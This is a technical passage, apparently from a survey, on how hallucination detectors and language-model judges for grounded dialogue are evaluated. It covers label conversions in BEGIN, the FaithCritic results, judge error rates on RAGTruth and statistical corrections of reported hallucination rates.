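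Dziri and colleagues suspect that the metric Q² handles partial hallucinations poorly, which may have affected the evaluation of FaithDial. T5's Q² score rose only from 75.2 to 79.5 when the model was trained on the edited conversations instead of the originals, whereas human evaluators found that hallucinations fell by more than half.

Q² can generate few questions, if any, from a generic reply. "That's nice" contains no name and no noun phrase beyond a pronoun. "I don't know much about NYC" might produce a question about what "I" don't know, which the filter removes. When no questions remain, Q² uses an NLI verdict for the whole reply. A neutral verdict scores 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so Q² classifies the reply as inconsistent with the source.

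About 20% of randomly chosen replies needed this fallback, but only 6% to 8% of those in the labelled test set did. Honovich and colleagues skipped small talk when they collected supported replies, and chose challenging, coherent examples of unsupported ones. Their results therefore apply to replies that make claims that can be checked. Q² classified 77.3% of these replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for an NLI model alone.

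Q² did much better at ranking systems. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems in which between 5% and 25% of replies were unsupported, and Q² scores had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true order. Even simple word overlap reached 0.88. Errors on single replies largely cancel out in an average over hundreds, so a detector can be good enough to choose between two versions of a system and still be a poor filter for individual replies. The simulation also made ranking easier, because the systems differed only in their share of unsupported replies. Real systems also differ in style, which can affect a detector's scores.

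### Generic replies at the bottom of the scale

In the 2022 tests on BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues compared each metric's scores across the three labels. Supported replies had the highest median score on every metric, but generic replies scored below unsupported ones on the word-overlap and embedding metrics.

This order is wrong for anyone who considers small talk less harmful than invented claims, but it follows from how the metrics work. GPT-2's claim about 46,000 metropolitan areas shares "New York", "state" and other words with its source, while "Hello there!" shares none. A developer who filters out the lowest-scoring replies would remove greetings first and keep many false statistics.

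Q² could not separate generic replies from unsupported ones at all. A plausible reason is that its fallback gives neutral small talk a score of 0.5, and a reply that is half supported and half invented can get the same score.

Trained classifiers return a label, so they don't depend on this order. The best reached a macro-averaged F1 of 45.9% on the three labels. A program that labelled every reply unsupported would get about 27%, so the classifiers had learned something, but far too little to replace human raters. The figures for NLI classifiers also depend on how Dziri and colleagues converted the labels.

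### When "neutral" means "generic"

The trouble comes from counting neutral as generic, because most hallucinations add something to the source without contradicting it.

In one example from the 2021 version, the source describes Tucson as the 68th-largest television market in the United States. The system replied that Tucson was one of the country's most visited cities and that television culture had largely influenced it. The source neither supports nor contradicts these claims, so the correct label is neutral under NLI and not attributable under BEGIN.

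| Classifier's label | Correct as NLI? | After conversion | Result on BEGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes | Generic | Counted as wrong |
| Contradiction | No | Not attributable | Counted as right |

A classifier that does its own task properly loses credit, and one that makes a mistake gains it.

We can estimate the size of the effect by imagining a perfect NLI classifier. In the 2022 data, 23.5% of replies are fully attributable, 70.1% are not attributable and 6.4% are generic. Suppose that 1.5% of the unsupported replies are contradictions, as in the 2021 development set, and the rest are neutral.

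| Neutral converted to | Accuracy of a perfect NLI classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 40% |
| Not attributable | 94% | 65% |

With the published conversion, a perfect classifier would score below the 45.9% that the best real one achieved. This estimate depends on the share of contradictions, but even if that share were 10%, the score would be only 45%. The low scores in BEGIN are therefore weak evidence that NLI classifiers are bad at recognising support. Converting "neutral" to "not attributable" would be fairer, although the classifier could then never return the "generic" label. The cleanest test checks only whether the classifier separates supported replies from all others, as *TRUE* does.

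Supported replies can be classed as neutral too. Across the datasets in *TRUE*, Steen and colleagues found about 2,700 supported texts to which their NLI model gave an entailment probability near zero, and it classed almost all of them as neutral. Nearly every text it classed as contradictory was unsupported, so a contradiction label is good evidence against a reply, while a neutral label is much weaker evidence. They therefore subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, which raised the average AUC by 1.9 points.

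### Three labels or five

In the 2021 version of BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues tested the same two models, BERT and T5, with both three and five labels, which allows a cleaner comparison. They trained the models on existing NLI datasets and on 7,900 examples they generated automatically, with equal numbers of each label.

To create hallucinations, the researchers changed the source text and had GPT-2 reply to the altered version. When they changed the Chihuahua's origin from Mexico to Maine, GPT-2 wrote that Maine's mayor loved Chihuahuas, which the original source didn't support. They created contradictions by negating human replies or replacing adjectives with their opposites.

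The table gives the best results on the development set. The second row, calculated from the published share of each label, gives the score a program would get by always choosing the most common label.

| | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| Always the most common label | 65.8% | 33.6% |
| Difference | 5.2 points | 12.8 points |

Accuracy is much higher with three labels than with five, but about two-thirds of the replies are neutral in the three-label scheme, so a program that labels every reply neutral would be right about two-thirds of the time. The five-label models improved more on their baseline. Accuracy figures from two schemes shouldn't be compared without the share of the most common label in each. Results on the larger test set were slightly lower, at 69.7% for three labels and 43.8% for five.

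The finer labels also showed which mistakes the models made. Three versions of BERT often confused hallucination with entailment, but seldom confused entailment with generic or off-topic text. The three-label scheme would count both errors as confusion between neutral and entailment, so a developer could not tell whether the model was classifying invented details or small talk as entailment. Mistaking invented details for entailment is far more dangerous in a product.

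Other errors came from single words. The BERT version trained only on an NLI collection classified the reply "I have never tried skiing" as contradicting a passage about what skiing is. The word "never" probably caused this error, and "didn't" apparently caused the model's error in an example about archery.

### Copied wording and long sources

Dziri and colleagues also found in 2022 that the metrics' scores depended heavily on how much a reply copied from its source, and that the metrics could not reliably separate supported paraphrases from unsupported replies. Trained classifiers make related mistakes. In the 2021 tests, one source stated that early skiers used one long pole or spear, and the reply claimed that they were the first to do so. All three versions of BERT labelled the reply as entailment.

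FaithDial shows that word overlap with the source can be a misleading measure of hallucination. T5 hallucinated much less when trained on the editors' paraphrases instead of the original replies, but its overlap with the source was lower (59.2 against 61.7). Human evaluators found the fewest hallucinations in the T5 version trained with InfoNCE, which had the lowest overlap of all the T5 versions, at 55.8.

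*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests the same weakness on summaries. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, then called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and right. Every metric did best on the easy summaries. The performance of older metrics, including the question-based QuestEval, dropped sharply on harder summaries. Specialised and prompted models also performed poorly on the hardest summaries.

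Long sources cause a separate problem because they lower the overlap score even when the reply is just as well supported. Suppose a reply consists of 14 words copied exactly from the source. With a source of 27 words, the average for Wizard of Wikipedia, the overlap score is 28/41, or 0.68. With a source of 271 words, the average for TopicalChat, it is 28/285, or 0.10. Dividing only by the length of the reply removes this effect, but an invented reply can still match more words by chance when the source is long.

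Dziri and colleagues found that the metrics performed substantially worse with longer sources. However, the longer sources in BEGIN come from different collections than the shorter ones, and the conversations in those collections also differ in topic and style. *TRUE* has a similar limitation. Its three best detectors all did worse on sources of more than 200 words, though two kept an AUC above 82.5 beyond 500 words. These results come mainly from summaries, because the longest source in its dialogue datasets has 174 words. A better test would keep the replies fixed and add irrelevant sentences to their sources.

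One of those three detectors, SummaC, tries to avoid the problem by splitting both texts into sentences. It runs an NLI model on every pair, keeps the best score for each generated sentence and averages those scores. This shortens the model's input but can miss support spread over two source sentences.

### FaithCritic

For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 34,000 hallucinated and faithful replies to make a detector called FaithCritic. It classified 71.6% of BEGIN's replies correctly. RoBERTa trained on the general NLI collection of Williams and colleagues reached 61.1%, and two versions trained on dialogue collections about consistency reached 59.8% and 58.8%. The FaithDial abstract describes FaithCritic's 12.8-point lead over the weakest version as a gain in F1, but the results table reports accuracy.

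Dziri and colleagues do not state how they converted BEGIN's generic replies for this two-way test. The conversion matters because a program that labels every reply unfaithful would also do well. If the test set had the label shares published for 2022, such a program would be right 76.5% of the time with generic replies counted as unfaithful, 74.9% with them left out, and 70.1% with them counted as faithful. FaithCritic's 71.6% beats it only in the last case, by 1.5 points. FaithCritic clearly improves on the other classifiers, but this result doesn't establish that it is a good detector on BEGIN.

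Comparing FaithCritic's rates with the human evaluation of FaithDial raises a further doubt. The rates cover the whole test set, while people judged 200 replies from each model.

| Model | Training data | Unfaithful, by FaithCritic | Hallucinated, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| T5 with loss truncation | Wizard of Wikipedia | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| T5 | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
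| T5 with loss truncation | FaithDial | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% |

The two columns are fairly close for models trained on the original conversations. For models trained on FaithDial, people found at least five times as many failures as FaithCritic did, probably because of the classifier's training data. All its human-labelled hallucinations were original replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, while many of its faithful examples were replies that FaithDial's editors had written. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise the editors' style, and a model trained on FaithDial writes in that style even when it invents something. Both methods still show that training on FaithDial helped, but FaithCritic's hallucination rate of 1.4% was far too low.

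### Why word overlap did so well on BEGIN

*TRUE* reports ROC AUC scores, here multiplied by 100, for detectors on eleven datasets. The table shows the scores on its three dialogue datasets and the average over nine datasets, which excludes two fact-checking collections because SummaC was trained on some of that data.

| Detector | BEGIN, 2021 | Q² data | DialFact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
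| Word overlap (F1) | 86.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 63.8 |
| BERTScore | 87.9 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| NLI model with 11 billion parameters | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| Q² | 79.7 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| Q², NLI and SummaC combined | 86.2 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.0 |

On average, the NLI model and Q² perform far better than word overlap, and combining detectors works better still. On BEGIN, however, word overlap beats both the NLI model and Q², and BERTScore does best of all.

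*TRUE* explains this by the difference in overlap. Supported replies in BEGIN have an average overlap of 0.55 with their sources, and unsupported ones 0.21. In the Q² data, the averages are 0.37 and 0.26. This explains the high AUC but not why the difference is so large in BEGIN.

The label conversion probably contributes, because generic and off-topic replies make up about half of the inconsistent class (33.6 of 66.4 points). These replies share few words with the source, so they should be easy to separate from supported ones, and the Q² data has no comparable group of easy cases.

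It's possible to work out how much this could explain. AUC compares every supported reply with every unsupported one, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the AUC for the easy replies, a, and the AUC for the others, b:

86.4 = 0.506a + 0.494b

Even if word overlap separated the easy replies perfectly, with a = 100, b would still be 72.5. Removing the easy replies could therefore lower the score by at most about 14 points, but the gap between BEGIN and the Q² data is 20.5 points. The rest must come from something else, such as the challenging examples that Honovich and colleagues selected. Researchers can measure the effect of removing the easy replies without new annotation, by using BEGIN's five labels to exclude generic and off-topic replies and recomputing the AUC.

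Steen and colleagues suggest another cause. BEGIN's 2021 replies come from two models, and one of them both uses more first-person pronouns and produces more unsupported replies. In BEGIN, the word "I" has a correlation of −0.35 with the support label, compared with −0.03 in the Q² data and 0.05 in DialFact. But BEGIN's rules count personal statements as hallucination, so a negative correlation would appear even if both models behaved identically. Computing the correlation separately for each model would show how much of it is due to differences between the models rather than the rules.

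The same difference in rules affects attempts to improve a detector. Steen and colleagues retrained an NLI model to ignore personal remarks by adding short conversational phrases to its training examples and keeping the original labels. Its AUC rose by 4.2 points on the Q² data and 3.3 on DialFact but fell by 1.0 on BEGIN, as expected if the labelling rules for the first two datasets allow such remarks and BEGIN's don't. A detector's score therefore partly depends on whether its developers and the annotators followed the same rule.

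### Which of these metrics are still in use

Many evaluators now use large language models as judges, but most older types of metric are still in use. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of current practice, lists Q², QuestEval and many NLI metrics in papers from 2023. Word overlap is now mostly used for other purposes. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) uses the word-overlap metric ROUGE to compare answers with human-written ones, and MiniCheck, a specialised checker, to test each statement against the source. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), however, ROUGE matched human judgements of factuality better than the embedding-based BERTScore did, because it captured repeated names and places.

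Researchers still use FaithCritic and BERTScore for dialogue. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) applies both, along with a newer hallucination judge, to methods for choosing a model's next word. On FaithDial, the standard method scored 28.5 with FaithCritic and 86.9 with the newer judge, but both detectors ranked the same method first and the same method last among the eleven tested. Such scores can help rank methods, but they need to be checked against human labels before being read as hallucination rates.

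*Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries written by models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, still used NLI scores as its main automatic measure. The researchers compared the scores with human ratings of 51 summaries. The best NLI measure correlated at only 0.30 with overall faithfulness, and with so few summaries the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5. The scores matched the ratings least well on unsupported claims, which are what a hallucination detector needs to find.

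## Using a language model to assign the labels

Evaluators can now prompt a large language model with their definition of support, the source, the conversation and the reply, and it returns a label. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Unlike an NLI classifier, a judge can follow special rules about opinions or refusals. But its labels depend on the wording of those rules, and evaluators have to measure its errors before they can trust a hallucination rate based on its labels.

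### What goes in and what comes out

Liu and colleagues published the instructions they used in October 2026 to test six judges on RAGTruth, whose annotators marked unsupported words in model responses. The judge receives the task, the source and the response. It chooses H, for hallucination, if at least one "substantive factual claim" contradicts the source or lacks support in it, even if the claim is true. Otherwise it chooses N, which explicitly covers refusals, omissions, reasonable inferences and harmless introductory wording.

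Five of the judges are decision models, which pick from a fixed list of labels and return a probability for each. The sixth, gpt-6-sol, is a general-purpose OpenAI model that had to return only a label and its own probability estimates, with no explanation. This format makes the labels easy to count. Other evaluators also ask for a reason or the unsupported words, which gives a person something to check but makes the output longer. Some requests fail in any format. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, retries failed requests a limited number of times and then sets aside those that still fail. Evaluators who do this should report how many they set aside.

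On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, three of the judges had almost the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Responses flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% | $0.09 |
| jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% | $10.97 |

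People had marked a hallucination in 35.3% of the responses. The share that each judge flags can be calculated from this figure and the judge's two error rates. Someone who used the judges' labels directly would report a hallucination rate of 26% with pplx and 52% with gpt-6-sol for the same responses. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, though probably not all 500 or so.

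Which judge is better depends on which error does more harm. pplx would give users few needless warnings, but it found only 57% of the responses with a single marked span, while gpt-6-sol found 91%. Stated confidence is a poor guide to which labels need a human check. gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors with a stated confidence of at least 90%, averaged over the five types of hallucination in the study.

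### Claims, context and panels

A judge can label the whole reply at once or check each claim separately. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the two approaches on four collections of summaries. The table gives average balanced accuracy for two sizes of the specialised checker MiniCheck and for two general-purpose models.

| Detector | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
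|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini-high | 76.2% | 72.1% |

Splitting helped the smallest model and hurt the other three. For GPT-4o and o3-mini-high, the prompts also differed, and the table shows the better of two whole-summary prompts, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. But splitting does give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject a fully supported reply with five claims about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

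Rewriting claims to make sense on their own, as VISTA does, adds another risk. If the rewriting model mistakes what "it" refers to, the judge labels a statement that the system never made. A judge that labels whole replies can read the conversation instead, but this does not always help. When Ren and colleagues showed six models the preceding exchange from real chats that had no source, F1 rose by 0.4 points for one model and fell by about 1.5 to 3.5 points for the others. But in the VISTA tests, the full conversation greatly helped GPT-5 find contradictions between turns, where the label depends on what was said earlier.

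Using a panel of judges to reduce errors has had disappointing results. The best panel in the study by Ren and colleagues had an F1 of 62.7, while the best single model reached 63.9. On RAGTruth, a majority vote of three decision models did worse than the best of them alone. Models often make the same mistakes, and two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one.

Liu and colleagues did better by consulting a second decision model only on the responses where the best model was least confident. This raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth to 84.6%, at a few percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. They used the same data to choose what share of responses to pass on, but results were at most about half a point lower in a check on separate portions of the data.

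### Two labels or several

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a method for judging summaries from FaithBench with a language model. Along with the summary it is judging, the model is given nine others of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. With these examples, o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% without them. Because the method needs labelled examples, it suits a fixed test set better than live conversations, where nobody has labelled other replies to the same source.

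The same judge labelled the summaries once with two labels and once with three. The table gives the number of summaries in each group, sorted by the label people had assigned.

| Human label | Two labels: inconsistent | Three labels: consistent | Three labels: benign | Three labels: unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted (396) | 322 | 84 | 18 | 294 |
| Questionable (67) | 38 | 28 | 13 | 26 |
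| Benign (84) | 34 | 51 | 10 | 23 |
| Consistent (203) | 27 | 179 | 4 | 20 |

Adding the third label did not make the judge better at distinguishing unwanted summaries from consistent ones. On these summaries, the three-label version has a balanced accuracy of 83.5% if "benign" counts as inconsistent and 82.2% if it counts as consistent, compared with 84.0% for the two-label version. The label also explained little, because the judge applied it to 45 summaries, including only 10 of the 84 that were benign. The researchers kept the two-label version for their leaderboard.

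People also find benign additions hard to identify, so this is a severe test of finer labels. Abstentions should be easier to identify. *CHORD* has its judge choose between correct, hallucination and abstention, then merges correct and abstention. It argues that a judge with only two labels is more likely to mistake an admission of uncertainty for an error. A third label can therefore be useful even if the final report has only two. Rates for particular types of hallucination need more caution. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) considers its models too inaccurate at classifying types to estimate such rates.

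No published study of grounded dialogue seems to compare one judge's yes-or-no verdicts under two-class and finer-grained instructions. Cho and colleagues come closest, testing models on Korean finance conversations with two classes and with four. They report overall scores for the two-class test but accuracy per class for the four-class test, so the results do not directly show whether the finer classes changed the yes-or-no verdicts.

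An experiment could settle this by giving one judge the same human-labelled replies under three sets of instructions:

1. Two labels with short definitions.
2. Two labels with definitions that also cover generic replies, abstentions and personal remarks.
3. A separate label for each of these kinds of reply, which the researchers merge into two afterwards.

The second version is necessary because the extra definitions that come with finer labels might improve the verdicts by themselves. If the second and third versions did equally well, the finer labels would only help with explanation. If one version is right and the other wrong on one reply in ten, about 900 replies would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy.

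### Replies that the instructions leave out

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen to abstentions when a judge has no rule for them. The benchmark has 842 tasks from 110 conversations between annotators and a system that searches a document collection. The annotators corrected the system's replies to produce reference answers. For 55 questions, the documents contained no answer, and a good reply had to say so.

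A standard faithfulness judge, which scores replies from 0 to 1, gave the reference answers to these questions an average of 0.18. It gave GPT-4o's replies 0.19 and Llama 3.1 405B's 0.21, although both models usually tried to answer. The judge could not distinguish a correct "I don't know" from an unsupported answer, so Katsis and colleagues added a second judge that detects "I don't know" replies and combined the two as follows.

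| | The reply answers at least partly | The reply says it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain at least part of the answer | Faithfulness score | 0 |
| The documents contain no answer | 0 | 1 |

The reference answers then scored 0.87 and both models 0.20, so each model declined about 11 of the 55 questions. A reply that declines an unanswerable question still gets full marks whatever else it contains, so "The documents don't name the mayor, but the city has six boroughs" would presumably score 1.

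*MTRAG-UN*, the follow-up by Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), adds questions that are too vague to answer. A good system should respond to them by asking what the user means. Such a reply is neither an answer nor a refusal, so the researchers used another judge for it, which judged 77 of 80 replies correctly. Under the judge's instructions, "I can't answer because I don't have your location" does not count as asking for clarification, because it doesn't ask for the location.

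Researchers still have not agreed on how to score small talk. Katsis and colleagues excluded ten conversational turns, such as "Thank you", from their scores, and Rosenthal and colleagues excluded such turns from the new benchmark because they lacked a suitable metric. Generic replies cause a related problem for judges that calculate the share of supported claims, because a reply with no claims gives 0/0. Evaluators should check whether the software then returns 0, 1 or a missing value.

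The score also depends on which source the judge receives. In *MTRAG-UN*, human-approved reference answers scored 0.85 for faithfulness when judged against the passages annotators had selected, but 0.69 against those a search program retrieved, probably because the search missed some of the supporting passages. The best model's replies scored 0.65 and 0.59 respectively. That model, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the judge. Its scores matched human ratings at least as well as those of the previous judge, GPT-4o-mini, but a separate judge would have removed the suspicion that it favoured its own replies.

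### One reply under two sets of instructions

Labels for personal remarks are harder to predict, because a judge may or may not treat an opinion as a factual claim. In a constructed example based on the New York passage, which mentions five boroughs but no mayor, the user asks who the mayor is. The system replies, "I'm not sure who the mayor is, but it's a wonderful city, with five boroughs."

| Part of the reply | BEGIN's 2022 instructions | Instructions of Liu and colleagues |
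|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure who the mayor is" | Conveys nothing about the city | Allowed as a refusal |
| "it's a wonderful city" | Unsupported, because opinions count | Not a substantive factual claim |
| "with five boroughs" | Supported | Supported |
| Whole reply | Not attributable | N, no hallucination |

Each label is correct under its own instructions. But if an evaluator gave a judge BEGIN's instructions and compared its labels with human labels that followed the other definition, the judge's label would look like a false alarm.

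*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* found, on 900 human-labelled answers, that judges given instructions about faithfulness often flagged answers that people had labelled factually correct. Instructions closer to the human criterion improved agreement with the human labels for the main judge, GPT-5-mini, on every dataset. A longer third version brought no consistent further gain. Evaluators should therefore compare the judge's instructions with those the annotators followed before they replace the judge or add detail to the prompt.

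### Checking a judge against people

Evaluators validate a judge by having people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's labels. They then revise the judge's instructions until the two sets of labels agree reasonably well. After several rounds, the instructions may fit the quirks of that sample, so evaluators need to hold back a second sample for a final check.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) follows this procedure with 540 labelled responses for revising the instructions and 108 for the final check. Both samples were balanced across languages and models. Of the judges tested, Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people on both samples, but it was too expensive for the full study, so the researchers chose Kimi K3. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 108 responses, the margin of error on that figure is still about six points.

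Overall agreement between a language model judge and human annotators can hide errors on particular types of hallucination. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industrial workflows, the judge and the annotators agreed in 176 of 224 cases (78.6%) on whether there was a hallucination. Both found one in 141 of these cases, but they did not always agree on its type. The judge over-reported procedural errors and missed many logical errors.

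For dialogue, the confusion table should have a row for each detailed human label, including those for generic replies, abstentions and personal remarks, even if the judge returns only two labels. A random sample may contain too few replies of these kinds. If generic replies were as common as in BEGIN's 2022 data, a sample of 200 would contain about 13. Evaluators can label extra generic replies, but must then give them less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

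### Correcting the reported rate

If a judge's error rates are known, its hallucination rate can be corrected. Let h be the true rate, a the share of hallucinated replies that the judge flags, and b the share of other replies that it passes. The judge then flags a share

r = ah + (1 − b)(1 − h)

of all replies. The first term is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for h gives

h = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

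Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen replies from a system, with these invented results.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| People found a hallucination | 32 | 2 |
| People found none | 48 | 118 |

Here a is 32/34, or 0.941, and b is 118/166, or 0.711, close to gpt-6-sol's figures on RAGTruth. The judge then labels 1,000 other replies from the same system and flags 400. The corrected rate is

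(0.400 + 0.711 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.711 − 1) = 17%

which is less than half the 40% that the judge reported. With n replies labelled by the judge alone, m₁ human-labelled replies with a hallucination and m₀ without one, the standard error is approximately

√(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − h)²b(1 − b)/m₀ + h²a(1 − a)/m₁) / (a + b − 1)

This gives a 95% margin of about 10 points. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples.

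The 200 human labels alone also give a rate of 17%, with a margin of only about 5 points. Adding the judge's labels doesn't improve this estimate, because uncertainty about its false alarms outweighs the benefit of 1,000 extra replies. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and found that using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate in every case. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

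A judge is more useful if developers can reuse its measured error rates for the next version of their system. If the judge flagged 35% of that version's replies, the corrected rate would be about 9%. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. On RAGTruth, however, pplx found 96% of the responses with three or more marked spans but only 57% of those with one. If a new version makes fewer errors per reply, such a judge will miss a larger share of its hallucinated replies, and the old correction will overstate the improvement.

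Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that reusing a correction can even reverse a comparison between models. In one test, Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions, and sharing one correction between the models made the better one look worse. The quantity a + b − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error in the measured rates. Fiedler recommends measuring it separately for each system before sharing a correction.

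In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more stable. It starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

h = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged among the other replies − share flagged in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the constructed example, both flagged shares are 40%, so the estimate stays at 17%. The method generally needs human labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from reuse.

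Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels, because both assume those labels are correct. The sample used to check a judge therefore needs several annotators per reply.
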